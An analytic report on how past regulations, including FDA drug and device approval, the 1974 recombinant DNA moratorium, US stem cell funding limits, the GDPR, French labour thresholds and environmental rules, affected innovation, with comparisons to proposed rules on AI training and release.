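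*Measuring the Pace of New Drug Development in the User Fee Era* (2000) found that the total time a new drug took to get from the laboratory to the market had not changed appreciably, despite faster approvals. The stages before the application must have grown longer by about as much as reviews had shortened. Patients may still have got drugs sooner than they would have without the law, since development times had been rising for decades.

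Faster reviews should encourage some more research. At the 10 percent discount rate that Peltzman used, receiving the same income 9 months earlier makes it worth about 7 percent more. That is a small incentive compared with the doubling of costs that Grabowski and colleagues attribute to the 1962 amendments. The approval figures show only that companies could sell finished drugs sooner. To find out whether companies also did more research, a researcher would have to count the drugs that entered human trials from the mid-1990s onwards and estimate how many would have entered them without the faster reviews.

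Faster approval can discourage innovation if it helps companies that sell copies. *Peltzman Revisited* studies the easing of rules on generic drugs in 2017. Many more manufacturers then began to sell generics, at lower prices. The paper estimates that this competition reduced the incentive to invent new drugs, although consumers gained more from cheaper medicines than they lost.

### Medical devices

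Congress extended the approval system to medical devices in 1976. The FDA sorts device types into three classes by risk and sets the strictest requirements for Class III, so researchers can compare products under different rules within one country.

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to bring out a new type of high-risk device spent 34 percent (7.2 months) longer in the approval process than the companies that followed it, which implies about 28 months for the first company and 21 for a follower. A delay that long costs at least 7 percent of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had found that the first company had an advantage instead.

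The technology's novelty explained little of the delay. The FDA may take longer to approve the first device because it has not yet decided what evidence to require, and later applicants benefit once it has. If so, each company has a reason to let a competitor go first, and the system discourages pioneers more than the average approval time suggests.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) provides better evidence on whether lighter rules increase development. The FDA has moved some established device types to lighter regulation and left others where they were. Rogers used patents, FDA records and insurance claims to compare the two groups. After the change, companies produced more new technologies of higher quality, and smaller, less experienced companies contributed much of the increase. More companies entered these markets, and the prices of medical procedures fell.

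The patent data matter because an inventor usually applies for a patent well before a product goes on sale. Faster approval of finished devices could put more of them on the market without any new inventions, but an increase in good patents suggests that companies were doing more development.

Rogers found no increase in severe adverse events, which became less common for mature technologies and where injured patients could more easily hold manufacturers liable. Rogers suggests that technical standards and the risk of lawsuits partly replaced approval before sale. In a summary of a 2023 version of the study, Rogers reported that adverse events fell most among the device types that the FDA considered riskiest. Rogers also estimated that deregulating 2,500 more Class II device types could be worth up to $55 billion a year.

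That estimate assumes that the remaining types would respond as the earlier ones did. But the FDA chose which types to deregulate, presumably picking devices that it understood well and had come to regard as safer than their rules implied, so we can infer little from the results about what would happen if it stopped reviewing unfamiliar ones.

### How far the comparison reaches AI

An unapproved drug earns its maker nothing. Its trials may teach researchers something, but the drug itself can't help them design the next one, whereas an AI model can help design its successor before it is released. A rule that delayed only the release of AI models would therefore probably slow AI development less than drug approval slows drug development, and the doubling of costs after 1962 isn't a forecast of such a rule's effect.

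The 1962 control over human trials resembles the proposed waiting periods for internal use of new models more closely than it resembles a release test. Both keep a developer from using a new product to advance its research. A law that combined a waiting period with a release test would therefore resemble the 1962 amendments more than a release test alone would. But an AI developer could still improve its methods with older models, whereas a drug company can't learn how a new drug affects patients by giving them an old one.

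Lost income can reduce research in both the drug and AI industries, but a given delay could cost an AI developer a much larger share of its income from a product. A patent normally prevents others from selling the same drug while the FDA reviews it, and usually lasts for years after approval, while an AI developer's lead lasts only a few months. But AI tests usually take weeks, while drug trials can take years. If AI models faced the 27-month reviews that drugs did in the late 1960s, a company that finishes a model every 6 months would have four newer ones before it could sell the first.

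Stern's finding probably applies to AI too. A company whose model has a new and dangerous ability may wait longest, because the regulator hasn't decided how to test for that ability. Competitors can then follow the procedure used for the first model. The limited release of GPT-5.6 is a possible example.

Rogers's safety results are harder to apply to AI because they concern established products that injure identifiable patients, who can sue a manufacturer able to pay. Frontier models are new by definition. The victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used, and a large enough attack could cause more damage than any developer could pay for. Lawsuits would then be a weaker substitute for testing before release.

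AI regulators could more easily copy the FDA's practice of recording dates. If developers had to report the dates of training, staff access and any application for release, researchers could see which stage a new rule had lengthened.

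## Limits on research itself: recombinant DNA and embryonic stem cells

The 1962 drug law controlled what companies could do with a new drug once they had made it, but two later restraints in biology applied to laboratory research. In 1974, scientists agreed to stop some experiments that joined genes from different organisms. In 2001, the US government refused to fund research on any newly created line of human embryonic stem cells. Both restraints therefore resemble a rule on training AI models more than a test before release.

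### Seven months without certain experiments

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. A bacterium that receives this DNA will copy it and may also make the protein it codes for, such as human insulin. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, joined genes from the gut bacterium *E. coli* to a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Some scientists feared that bacteria carrying the virus's DNA might escape and give people cancer. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that his group put off its experiments until it could be sure there was no risk.

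By 1973, researchers could use bacteria to copy DNA from almost any organism, and that June, scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. Berg met seven colleagues at MIT in April 1974, and *Science* published their open letter on July 26. In it, they asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment: putting genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that lacked them, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. They also called for an international conference and guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

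The conference met at Asilomar, California, from February 24 to 27, 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, including 21 from the news media, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. In votes by show of hands, an overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume if laboratories kept the new organisms contained.

*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. The lowest was for joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature, and it required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench. The highest required air locks, showers and treatment of the laboratory's air and waste. For riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off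 limits, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with toxin genes.

### Guidelines and their relaxation

NIH (1976) turned these recommendations into guidelines that took effect on June 23. They bound NIH's own laboratories and the researchers it funded. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply. Members of Congress proposed stricter laws, from laboratory licences to a complete halt, but none of the bills reached a vote in either chamber. Several states and local governments passed their own rules.

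NIH loosened the guidelines as scientists gained experience and concluded that they had overestimated the risks. The table shows the main changes alongside the progress of bacterial insulin, the first recombinant drug.

| Date | Change in the rules | Progress towards a product |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Moratorium on some experiments | |
| February 1975 | Asilomar conference ends most of the moratorium | |
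| April 1976 | | Investors and scientists found Genentech |
| June 1976 | First NIH guidelines | |
| August 1978 | | Genentech and its partners make human insulin in bacteria |
| December 1978 | Looser guidelines | |
| January 1980 | Less containment for many experiments with the bacterial strain used in about 80 percent of studies | |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with that strain | |
| October 1982 | | US regulators approve the insulin for sale |

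### What the date of bacterial insulin can show

Researchers made insulin in bacteria four years after the letter. If the seven-month moratorium delayed this result by its full length, they would have succeeded in January 1978 without it. The true delay could be shorter, because the letter stopped only some experiments and scientists could improve their methods in the meantime, or longer, because the containment rules lasted for years.

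Those rules slowed one method of making human insulin but still allowed a faster one. In 1978 a Harvard group took its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, because the guidelines required the highest level of containment for its work. The experiment failed because rat DNA contaminated it. Genentech's competing team had built its insulin genes chemically instead of taking DNA from human cells, so it could work under much lighter containment.

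Products generally arrived later than scientists had predicted at Asilomar. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, blames unexpected difficulties in manipulating genes for useful purposes. Berg had led the moratorium and had reason to play down any harm it did, but the timing supports his explanation. The number of products began to grow steadily only in the mid-1980s, several years after NIH had exempted most of the research.

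None of this shows when insulin would have arrived without the restraint. Estimating that would require a country or group of scientists that carried on as before, but there was none, because the moratorium was worldwide and other governments later issued similar guidelines. The technique was also too new to have a trend to project. An analyst could compare the forbidden experiments with those the letter allowed, but scientists who gave up forbidden experiments probably did more of the allowed ones, which would exaggerate the effect.

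### The 2001 limit on federal money

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human ones in 1998. Isolating them destroyed an embryo, and since 1995 Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroyed embryos. So Thomson used money from Geron, a biotechnology company.

In August 2000 the Clinton administration prepared to fund research on embryonic stem cells that others had already derived, and NIH invited proposals. President George W. Bush put those proposals on hold after taking office. On August 9, 2001, he announced that scientists could use federal money only for cell lines that already existed. A line is a population of cells that a laboratory keeps growing from one original sample. Private and state money remained unrestricted.

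The policy was looser than what came before, since the government had never funded such research, and was restrictive only compared with what scientists had expected under Clinton. It became tighter over time as newer and better lines appeared that federal grants could not support. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, which made them of little use for treating patients.

### Estimating the missing American research

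In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured the policy's effect by counting citations to 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, which they took from an NIH report of June 2001. They reasoned that scientists who build on a discovery normally cite it.

For the counterfactual, they used 51 important papers on RNA interference (RNAi), a method of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, and both then spread abroad at similar rates. Bush's policy did not apply to RNAi, and the methods differed too much for a laboratory to switch easily from one field to the other. The comparison amounts to:

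(US growth ÷ foreign growth, stem cells) ÷ (US growth ÷ foreign growth, RNAi)

Suppose that American citations to the RNAi papers tripled while foreign ones quadrupled, a ratio of 0.75. Suppose also that American citations to the stem cell papers rose to only 1.5 times their earlier level while foreign ones quadrupled, a ratio of 0.375. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives 0.5, so American citations to the stem cell papers are half of what the RNAi papers would lead us to expect. The division removes the effect of science's general spread to other countries, which would otherwise look like an effect of the policy. Furman and colleagues make the same kind of comparison using a regression that also accounts for each paper's age and popularity.

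They estimate that American follow-on research was 51 percent below the expected level in 2001, 59 percent below in 2002–03 and 29 percent below in 2004–07. The shortfall was largest in 2003, and by 2007 they could no longer detect one.

Returning to the expected rate did not make up for the work that scientists had missed. If the expected amount of American research had been the same every year, the shortfalls over seven years would add up to nearly three years' worth. American scientists did not necessarily end up three years behind, because they could read and build on what foreign laboratories published. A company that pauses AI training can't learn as much from rivals that keep their methods secret.

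The large fall in 2001 is hard to attribute to the August announcement. Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so most papers from 2001 reflect decisions scientists made before August. They suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged the research. Their estimate for 2001 therefore reflects the effect of expecting a rule at least as much as the effect of the rule itself.

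Changing the comparison group gave mixed results. Furman and colleagues found a similar fall and recovery when they compared the stem cell papers with papers published next to them in the same journals. When they used research on adult and animal stem cells instead, they found a significant fall only in 2002–03. They consider this a poor comparison because scientists could move between the two kinds of work. But if scientists had left human embryonic cells for the other work, the measured fall should have been larger. The policy may have held back both kinds of research, since many laboratories did both, or American stem cell research may have lost ground for some other reason.

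### Why other studies found little or no fall

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues counted papers on human embryonic stem cells and found that the limits on research had no significant overall effect after a brief lag. American scientists contributed to 34 percent of the 1,847 papers published up to 2010, the same share as in RNA interference (RNAi) research.

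Much of the disagreement comes from timing. Only 42 of those papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a severe early fall would barely change a share calculated over the whole period. The two studies also measure different things. The 16 papers that Furman and colleagues followed averaged about 32 citations a year each, far too many to have come only from such a small field, so many of the citing papers must have been reviews or studies of other cells.

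*Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell* (Moon and Cho, 2014) separated research by purpose. Federal grants could not support deriving new stem cell lines, and the American share of papers on that work fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 14 percent in 2002–05. The share of papers on how the cells develop into other types rose from 25 to 32 percent. Scientists could do much of that research with the approved lines.

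We would expect this pattern if the policy caused the fall, but the numbers are tiny. The percentages for derivation are consistent with counts as small as 2 out of 8 and 5 out of 36. The American share must also have recovered by 2006–08, since it was 24 percent for 1998–2008 as a whole.

The result depends heavily on the method, even with the same data. Across all human embryonic stem cell research, the American share rose by 7 percentage points between the first two periods, while the American share of RNAi papers fell by 8. A simple difference-in-differences would therefore suggest that the policy increased the American share by about 15 points, the opposite of what Furman and colleagues found. There are too few early stem cell papers to support that conclusion, but they are also weak evidence of a large loss.

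None of the three studies directly measures how much the policy slowed the field worldwide. If Americans would otherwise have done a third of the research and did only half of that, world output would have fallen by about 17 percent, assuming nobody else did more. Extra work abroad would have reduced the loss, and Vakili and colleagues cite interviews with scientists in China, India and Brazil who saw American reluctance as a chance to become important in the field.

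### Private donors, states and foreign partners

Scientists at wealthy universities were the first to find other funding. Furman and colleagues estimate that the average fall was 33 percent at the 25 leading American universities and 46 percent at other American institutions. The leading universities recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006.

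Scientists who used private money faced extra costs because they had to keep the work physically and organisationally separate from anything that federal grants paid for. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was limiting his work on human embryonic cells because it took time and resources from other projects. A separate laboratory needed its own staff and equipment, which a small research group could rarely afford. The chip controls on China probably also affected some groups more than others.

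Working with foreign partners was another way around the policy. Papers by purely American teams fell the most, while joint papers by American and foreign scientists fell only in 2001. Vakili and colleagues found that Americans working on these cells wrote 3.9 times as many papers with partners from countries with permissive rules as with partners from restrictive ones. In the comparison fields, the ratio was 1.5.

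In December 2005, New Jersey became the first state to pay out research grants, so state programmes can't explain why the recovery began in 2004. But they did affect where the work happened. From about 2007, output grew in the states that had started funding early and fell in those that never did. California accounted for 30 percent of American papers.

Legal restrictions in other countries seem to have held back research more than the American funding limit did. Vakili and colleagues calculated the shares of papers in the table, which cover about 1999 to 2010.

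| Authors' country | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNAi |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with permissive rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

Restrictive countries such as Germany, Italy and Japan produced less than half the share of embryonic stem cell papers that their other research would suggest. Some of that gap may reflect public attitudes as well as law. German law banned scientists from deriving new stem cell lines, even with private funding.

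### Why the moratorium held and the funding limit leaked

| | Moratorium of 1974 | Funding limit of 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | Leading scientists in the field | The president |
| Whom it covered | Scientists worldwide | Users of US federal money |
| Support among scientists | Broad, despite protests | Little |
| Ways to continue the work | None that colleagues accepted | Donors, companies, states, foreign partners |
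| What would end it | A conference on the risks | Nothing specified |
| Length | 7 months | 7 years and 7 months |

Only a few laboratories could do the experiments described in the 1974 letter, and their leaders knew one another. A scientist who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the result or keeping colleagues' respect. Because everyone stopped at the same time, nobody lost a discovery to a rival by obeying. Scientists also cooperated because, as Berg recalls, they did not want others to write the rules for them.

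The moratorium was short because the scientists who called for it had said what would end it. They had asked a technical question about safety, which a conference could answer at least provisionally. The stem cell policy lasted until President Obama reversed it on March 9, 2009. It rested on a moral objection to destroying embryos, which no experiment could settle.

Shared norms did not hold as well in later genetic research. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report, Vermeer (2024) describes how scientists called in 2015 for a halt to editing the genes of human embryos for reproduction. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that the first gene-edited babies had been born from embryos he had edited. Other researchers had known of his plan and had not stopped it. Some scientists then proposed a global moratorium, but others opposed it.

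### Asilomar as a guide to AI

Berg doubted that another Asilomar could settle modern disputes such as those over stem cells and genetically modified crops, because they involve economic self-interest and deep ethical disagreement. Vermeer similarly argues that an AI moratorium is unlikely to succeed while researchers disagree about the risks. He notes that developers promptly ignored the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, as did many of the people who signed it.

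The commercial stakes are much higher for AI than they were for recombinant DNA. As Berg and colleagues acknowledged in 1975, nobody had yet put recombinant DNA to practical use, so the moratorium delayed scientists' work but hardly reduced sales. Scientists could also use the same laboratories for other experiments. An AI developer could lose both money and customers during a long pause.

Recombinant DNA had already attracted commercial interest by 1975, though. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* notes that company representatives attended Asilomar and that researchers already hoped to make insulin with bacteria. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Most companies followed the NIH guidelines even after investors had begun to fund the industry. Restraint is therefore possible despite profit motives, but the guidelines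 let companies continue nearly all their work, so compliance burdened them much less than a halt would have.

The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 also show that companies with a lot to lose will sometimes stop work. But each company acted alone, mostly for only days or weeks. The biologists of 1974 had everyone else's agreement to stop, and Anthropic has named such agreement as a condition for a longer pause.

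Frontier AI training is easier to monitor than recombinant DNA research was, because it requires thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. In 1974 a forbidden experiment needed only an ordinary laboratory, and outsiders would have struggled to detect it. Vermeer suggests that if dangerous AI continues to need such equipment, governments could adapt the controls used for nuclear materials, which rely on inspectors monitoring physical goods rather than on scientists' shared norms.

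## Privacy, labour and pollution rules: statistical studies of innovation

The restraints on recombinant DNA and stem cells applied to research itself, but most regulation doesn't mention research. A privacy law, a labour code or a pollution limit changes the cost of running a business, which can lead companies to invent more or less. Economists have studied such rules using records of thousands of companies or millions of products, so one company's luck affects the results much less than it would among a handful of frontier AI developers. They found that new products became rarer after Europe's privacy law took effect and that French labour rules seem to discourage minor inventions, but that some pollution rules have led companies to invent more.

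### Apps after the EU's privacy law

The GDPR, the EU law that later delayed some AI releases in Europe, took effect on May 25, 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and almost a million fewer a year later. About 100,000 apps normally disappeared each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the law took effect.

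New apps were harder to count because the researchers often found an app only months after its launch. Apps launched late in the study had less time to be found, which could have looked like a fall in launches. The researchers therefore counted apps found within the same time after launch, for example within the launch quarter, and compared the counts before and after the law. By this measure, new apps fell by 47.2 percent.

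The study had no good comparison group, because most apps are on sale worldwide and the law covers any company that handles EU residents' data. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared. The share in six other countries, including India and Japan, ranged from 37.7 to 50 percent, so either the law or some other factor affected developers everywhere.

Janßen and colleagues offer other evidence that the law was responsible. Among apps that asked for sensitive information, such as a user's location or contacts, 29.7 percent disappeared within a quarter, about twice the rate for other apps. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

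In *Response*, the computer scientists Kollnig and Binns (2022) blame Google for much of the decline. In December 2017, Google announced that it would require apps to work with recent versions of Android, and it then removed many that developers had not updated. The critique, on a University of Oxford (2022) website, points out that 116,654 apps vanished in one day, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about 3 percent of its apps between the second and third quarters of 2018. Google had also said it would remove apps that collected sensitive information without a privacy policy, which could explain why apps that collected such information disappeared faster.

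This objection is stronger for the apps that disappeared than for those never launched. Launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. But they began to fall on both stores before the law took effect, and on Google's store they dropped from about 200,000 a quarter before the law to about 60,000 by 2020. Developers may have been anticipating the law, as Janßen and colleagues argue, or the market for new apps may have been shrinking anyway. Whatever the cause, developers had not simply postponed their apps, or launches would have recovered.

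### Whether users missed the lost apps

The apps that disappeared around the time of the law had few users and together made up only about 3.3 percent of the market. The apps that developers never launched could matter more. If developers knew in advance which apps would succeed, higher costs would stop only the failures, and total use of new apps would hardly change. If they had no idea, use would fall by the same proportion as the number of apps. Janßen and colleagues estimated use from the number of ratings each app received.

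| Measure of new apps | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| All new apps | −47.2% |
| New apps that reached 10,000 installations | −43.7% |
| New apps that reached 100,000 installations | −40.0% |
| Use of new apps, relative to the number of Android users | −45.3% |

Use fell almost as much as launches, so many of the missing apps would have been popular. To put a value on the loss, Janßen and colleagues estimated consumer surplus, the measure that Peltzman had used for drugs. It falls by less than the number of apps, because people can switch to a similar one. In their model, the value of a random selection of *N* apps is roughly proportional to:

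*N*^(1 − σ)

Here σ measures how easily one app replaces another, with 1 meaning perfect substitutes. Its estimated value is 0.36. Removing 47.2 percent of the apps leaves 0.528 of them, and 0.528 to the power 0.64 is about 0.66, a loss of about a third. The full calculation gives 32 percent. If developers can predict success slightly, as the figures for popular apps suggest, the loss is 17.5 percent. If apps are much closer substitutes, with a σ of 0.75, it is about 13 percent.

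These estimates are for the long run, after new apps have replaced all the old ones. They are also based on the assumption that the law caused the whole fall in launches, so if there were other causes, the law did less harm. Janßen and colleagues estimate the loss at about $29 a year for each user, and the gain from apps that ask for less sensitive information at $1 to $11, but they have little confidence in the dollar value of the loss.

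The calculation assumes that the remaining apps did not change. Some developers may have made smaller improvements, such as adding features to an existing app, instead of launching a new one. If they did, users lost less than these figures suggest, but a count of launches doesn't include such improvements.

### Investment in young companies

In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), Jia, Jin and Wagman studied venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in return for a share of ownership. They compared technology ventures in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world, a clearer comparison group than the app researchers had. They used two commercial databases of investment deals, which INFORMS names in *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*. After the law took effect in 2018, European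 ventures made fewer deals and raised less money relative to the others. The effects were much smaller between 2016, when the law was adopted, and 2018. The losses were largest for the newest companies, companies that worked with data and companies that sold to consumers.

The evidence that investment fell is stronger than the evidence on how much it fell, because estimates vary between versions of this research. ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) reports that an early version found 18 percent fewer deals and a fall of more than half in the money invested. A press release on PR Newswire about an analysis by Jia and Wagman gives 26.1 percent fewer deals a month and 33.8 percent less money per deal, which together imply that total investment fell by about half. AdExchanger reports that the published version found a 36 percent fall in investment.

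The comparison can also exaggerate the worldwide loss. Suppose European and American ventures each raise $100 million a month, and investors then move $10 million a month from Europe to the United States. European ventures now raise $20 million a month less than American ones, although the total hasn't changed.

In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that some American investors turned to companies closer to home after the law took effect. American investors also joined more deals led by European investors, which made up for part of the fall. In a later version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) report that Americans led deals or invested alone less often. European ventures may therefore have lost foreign investors' help in judging and organising deals, as well as some of their money.

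The main study covers only about a year after the law took effect. Some companies that didn't raise money in 2018 may have done so later, so the results can't show whether projects were delayed or cancelled.

### The French threshold at 50 employees

French labour law requires companies that reach 50 employees to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. Many companies stay just below 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), used this threshold to estimate how much the rules reduce invention.

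In their model, a company earns the same profit from each of its product lines, and a successful invention adds one more line. The labour rules work like a tax τ on all the profits of a company above the threshold. A company one line short of the threshold therefore weighs the profit from one new line against a tax on every line it owns. The table shows how much companies invent per product line, compared with a small company far from the threshold. *m* is the number of lines at the threshold, and η reflects how quickly research becomes more expensive as a company does more of it.

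| Company's position | Formula | With the study's values |
|---|---|---|
| Far below the threshold | 1 | 1 |
| One product line below it | (1 − τ*m*)^(1/(η − 1)) | 0.40 |
| Above it | (1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)) | 0.95 |

Aghion and colleagues tested these predictions with patent records from 1994 to 2007 for 182,347 companies that started with 10 to 100 employees. The share of companies with a patent rises steadily with size, dips just below 50 employees and then rises more slowly. Companies just below the threshold might differ from others in ways unrelated to the law, so the researchers also looked at exporting manufacturers whose foreign markets happened to grow. Market growth of 10 percent led to about 1.1 percent more patents on average, but the increase was significantly smaller for companies with 45 to 49 employees.

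The slower rise above the threshold implies that the rules cost about as much as a 2.6 percent tax on profit. In the model, this reduces innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent and annual economic growth from 1.72 to 1.62 percent. At those rates, the French economy would take ten years to grow as much as it otherwise would in about nine years and five months. A rule can therefore cause a growing delay without ever stopping a particular project.

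The national total is much less certain than the dip below 50 employees. It depends on the difference between two slopes, 1.801 for smaller companies and 1.709 for larger ones. That difference of 0.092 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.11, so it could easily be due to chance. When Aghion and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty, a quarter of their estimates of the loss were below about 1 percent and a quarter were above 10.5 percent. Among exporting manufacturers, however, the slopes implied a loss of 15 percent, and the responses to growing markets implied 14 percent.

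### Minor inventions and major ones

A company about to cross the threshold has a reason to pursue a large invention, because a small one may not earn enough to pay for the new obligations. To test this, Aghion and colleagues compared the 10 percent of patents most cited by later patents with the rest. The dip below 50 employees is clear for the less-cited patents and barely visible for the most-cited ones. They found much the same when they measured a patent's originality by comparing its text with earlier patents.

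If the rules mainly prevent minor inventions, they do less damage than a count of patents suggests, but the difference isn't large. When Aghion and colleagues included both minor and major inventions in the model, the estimated loss fell from 5.7 to 5.3 percent.

When their markets grew, companies just below the threshold also patented more automation, which would let them produce more without hiring. The labour rules therefore changed what companies invented as well as how much they invented.

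Labour laws vary in their effects on innovation. Aghion and colleagues cite research which found that protection against unfair dismissal increased innovation in American states, perhaps because employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer could not easily fire them. They also cite a study of multinational companies which found that strict employment protection reduced major inventions but not minor ones, the opposite of what Aghion and colleagues found.

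### The Porter hypothesis

In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter argued that environmental rules could help a country's companies compete with foreign rivals by prompting them to innovate. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis and distinguish two forms. In the weak form, well-designed rules lead companies to invent more, at least in ways that reduce pollution. In the strong form, those inventions save or earn companies more than the rules cost them. The strong form is more controversial because it implies that companies had been missing profitable inventions before the rules prompted them to search.

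Jaffe and Palmer, in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), compared manufacturing industries over time, allowing for lasting differences between industries. When an industry spent more to comply with environmental rules, its research spending later rose significantly. But they found little evidence that its patents increased.

Jaffe and Palmer's results support the weak form if we measure innovation by research spending, but not if we measure it by patents. Companies may have spent the money adapting existing equipment, or made improvements they didn't patent. American drug companies also spent more on research after 1962 while producing fewer new drugs, so higher spending alone isn't good evidence of more invention. The results don't establish the strong form, which depends on whether the inventions covered the cost of compliance.

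### The European carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System, which opened in 2005, requires more than 12,000 power stations and factories to hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Companies can trade permits, so a company that cuts its emissions can buy fewer or sell more.

The rules apply to individual plants above a certain size, but companies do research for all their plants together. Two very similar companies can face different rules because one has a slightly larger furnace. *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) matched 3,428 regulated companies with 4,373 unregulated ones in the same countries and industries, with similar ages, sales and patent histories. It then compared how the two groups' low-carbon patents changed between 2000–04 and 2005–09.

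| | Matched regulated companies | All regulated companies in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 3,428 | 5,568 |
| Extra low-carbon patents, 2005–09 | 84 | 183 |
| Increase in their low-carbon patents | 36.2% | 9.1% |
| Increase in all low-carbon patents at the European Patent Office | 0.38% | 0.83% |

The 36.2 percent increase amounts to only one extra patent for every 41 companies. Low-carbon technology's share of all European patents rose from 2 to 4 percent after 2005, but the carbon market explains only about 2 percent of the rise in low-carbon patents. Oil prices had also risen sharply, which gave every company a reason to save energy.

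The second column depends on Calel and Dechezleprêtre's strong assumption that the market produced at most two extra patents per company, even for companies with dozens. If the market had instead raised every regulated company's low-carbon patents by 36.2 percent, it would have produced about 580 extra patents, which is three times their figure but still less than 3 percent of all low-carbon patents.

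Regulated companies' patents for other technologies rose by 1.9 percent, so low-carbon research did not displace their other research. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also studied 12,000 companies likely to supply or buy low-carbon technology and found no convincing effect on them.

Calel (2020), in *Adopt or Innovate*, later found that regulated British companies had more low-carbon patents and research spending, but did not necessarily emit less carbon per unit of output in the short term. Earlier emissions markets had mostly led companies to install existing equipment. After the United States introduced a market for sulphur dioxide permits in 1995, patents for controlling that gas fell sharply. A rule can therefore reduce pollution without much invention, or prompt inventions that don't reduce pollution right away.

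These results support the weak form of the Porter hypothesis for a small group of companies. The strong form requires that the companies gained more from their patents than they paid for permits, which the results don't show.

### The catalytic converter

American car standards produced a much more visible technical change. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars from the 1975 model year to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than 1970 models. No car on sale could meet that standard. Carmakers objected that the deadline was impossible, and the government postponed the full limits and set weaker interim ones. Even so, by 1975 most new American cars had a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns these gases into carbon dioxide and water.

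The engineer Eugene Houdry had developed catalytic converters for exhaust gases by the 1950s, so the Clean Air Act did not cause the original invention. ITIF (2011), a Washington think tank, follows the economist Joseph Schumpeter in distinguishing invention (the first development of an idea) from innovation (its commercial success) and diffusion (its widespread use). The Act mainly affected innovation and diffusion. It gave suppliers a reason to make converters durable and cheap enough for mass production. The government also had to ensure a supply of unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalyst.

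The law's role in the spread of catalytic converters is fairly clear, even without an unregulated American car industry for comparison. Drivers pay for the converter but most of the benefit goes to other people, so few buyers would have chosen one voluntarily. It is much harder to know what carmakers' engineers would have developed had they not been working on exhaust gases. The case shows that a strict standard can speed up one technology, but not that it speeds up an industry's research in general.

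### Why the effects differ

Companies tend to invent whatever reduces the cost of a rule. The carbon market charges for each tonne of emissions, so inventions that cut emissions save money. French labour law makes it expensive to employ a fiftieth person, and companies near the threshold turned towards automation. Much of the GDPR's cost comes from legal advice, record-keeping and limits on advertising, which technical inventions rarely remove. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) lists 12 conditions that affect whether a rule leads to invention, but does not require all of them to hold.

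Fixed costs affect small projects most. If complying with a rule costs $5,000 per product, a developer will drop an app they expect to earn $4,000 but not one they expect to earn $1 million. That fits the large fall in new apps and the greater loss of investment among the newest companies. The regulated companies in the carbon study, by contrast, made up only about one in 5,500 companies in the data but had filed about one in twelve low-carbon patents in the five years before the market opened.

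A developer slightly below the training compute or revenue thresholds in California's SB 53 has some reason to stay there, as French companies do at 49 employees. But reporting duties cost little compared with a frontier training run, so any such effect on frontier models should be small.

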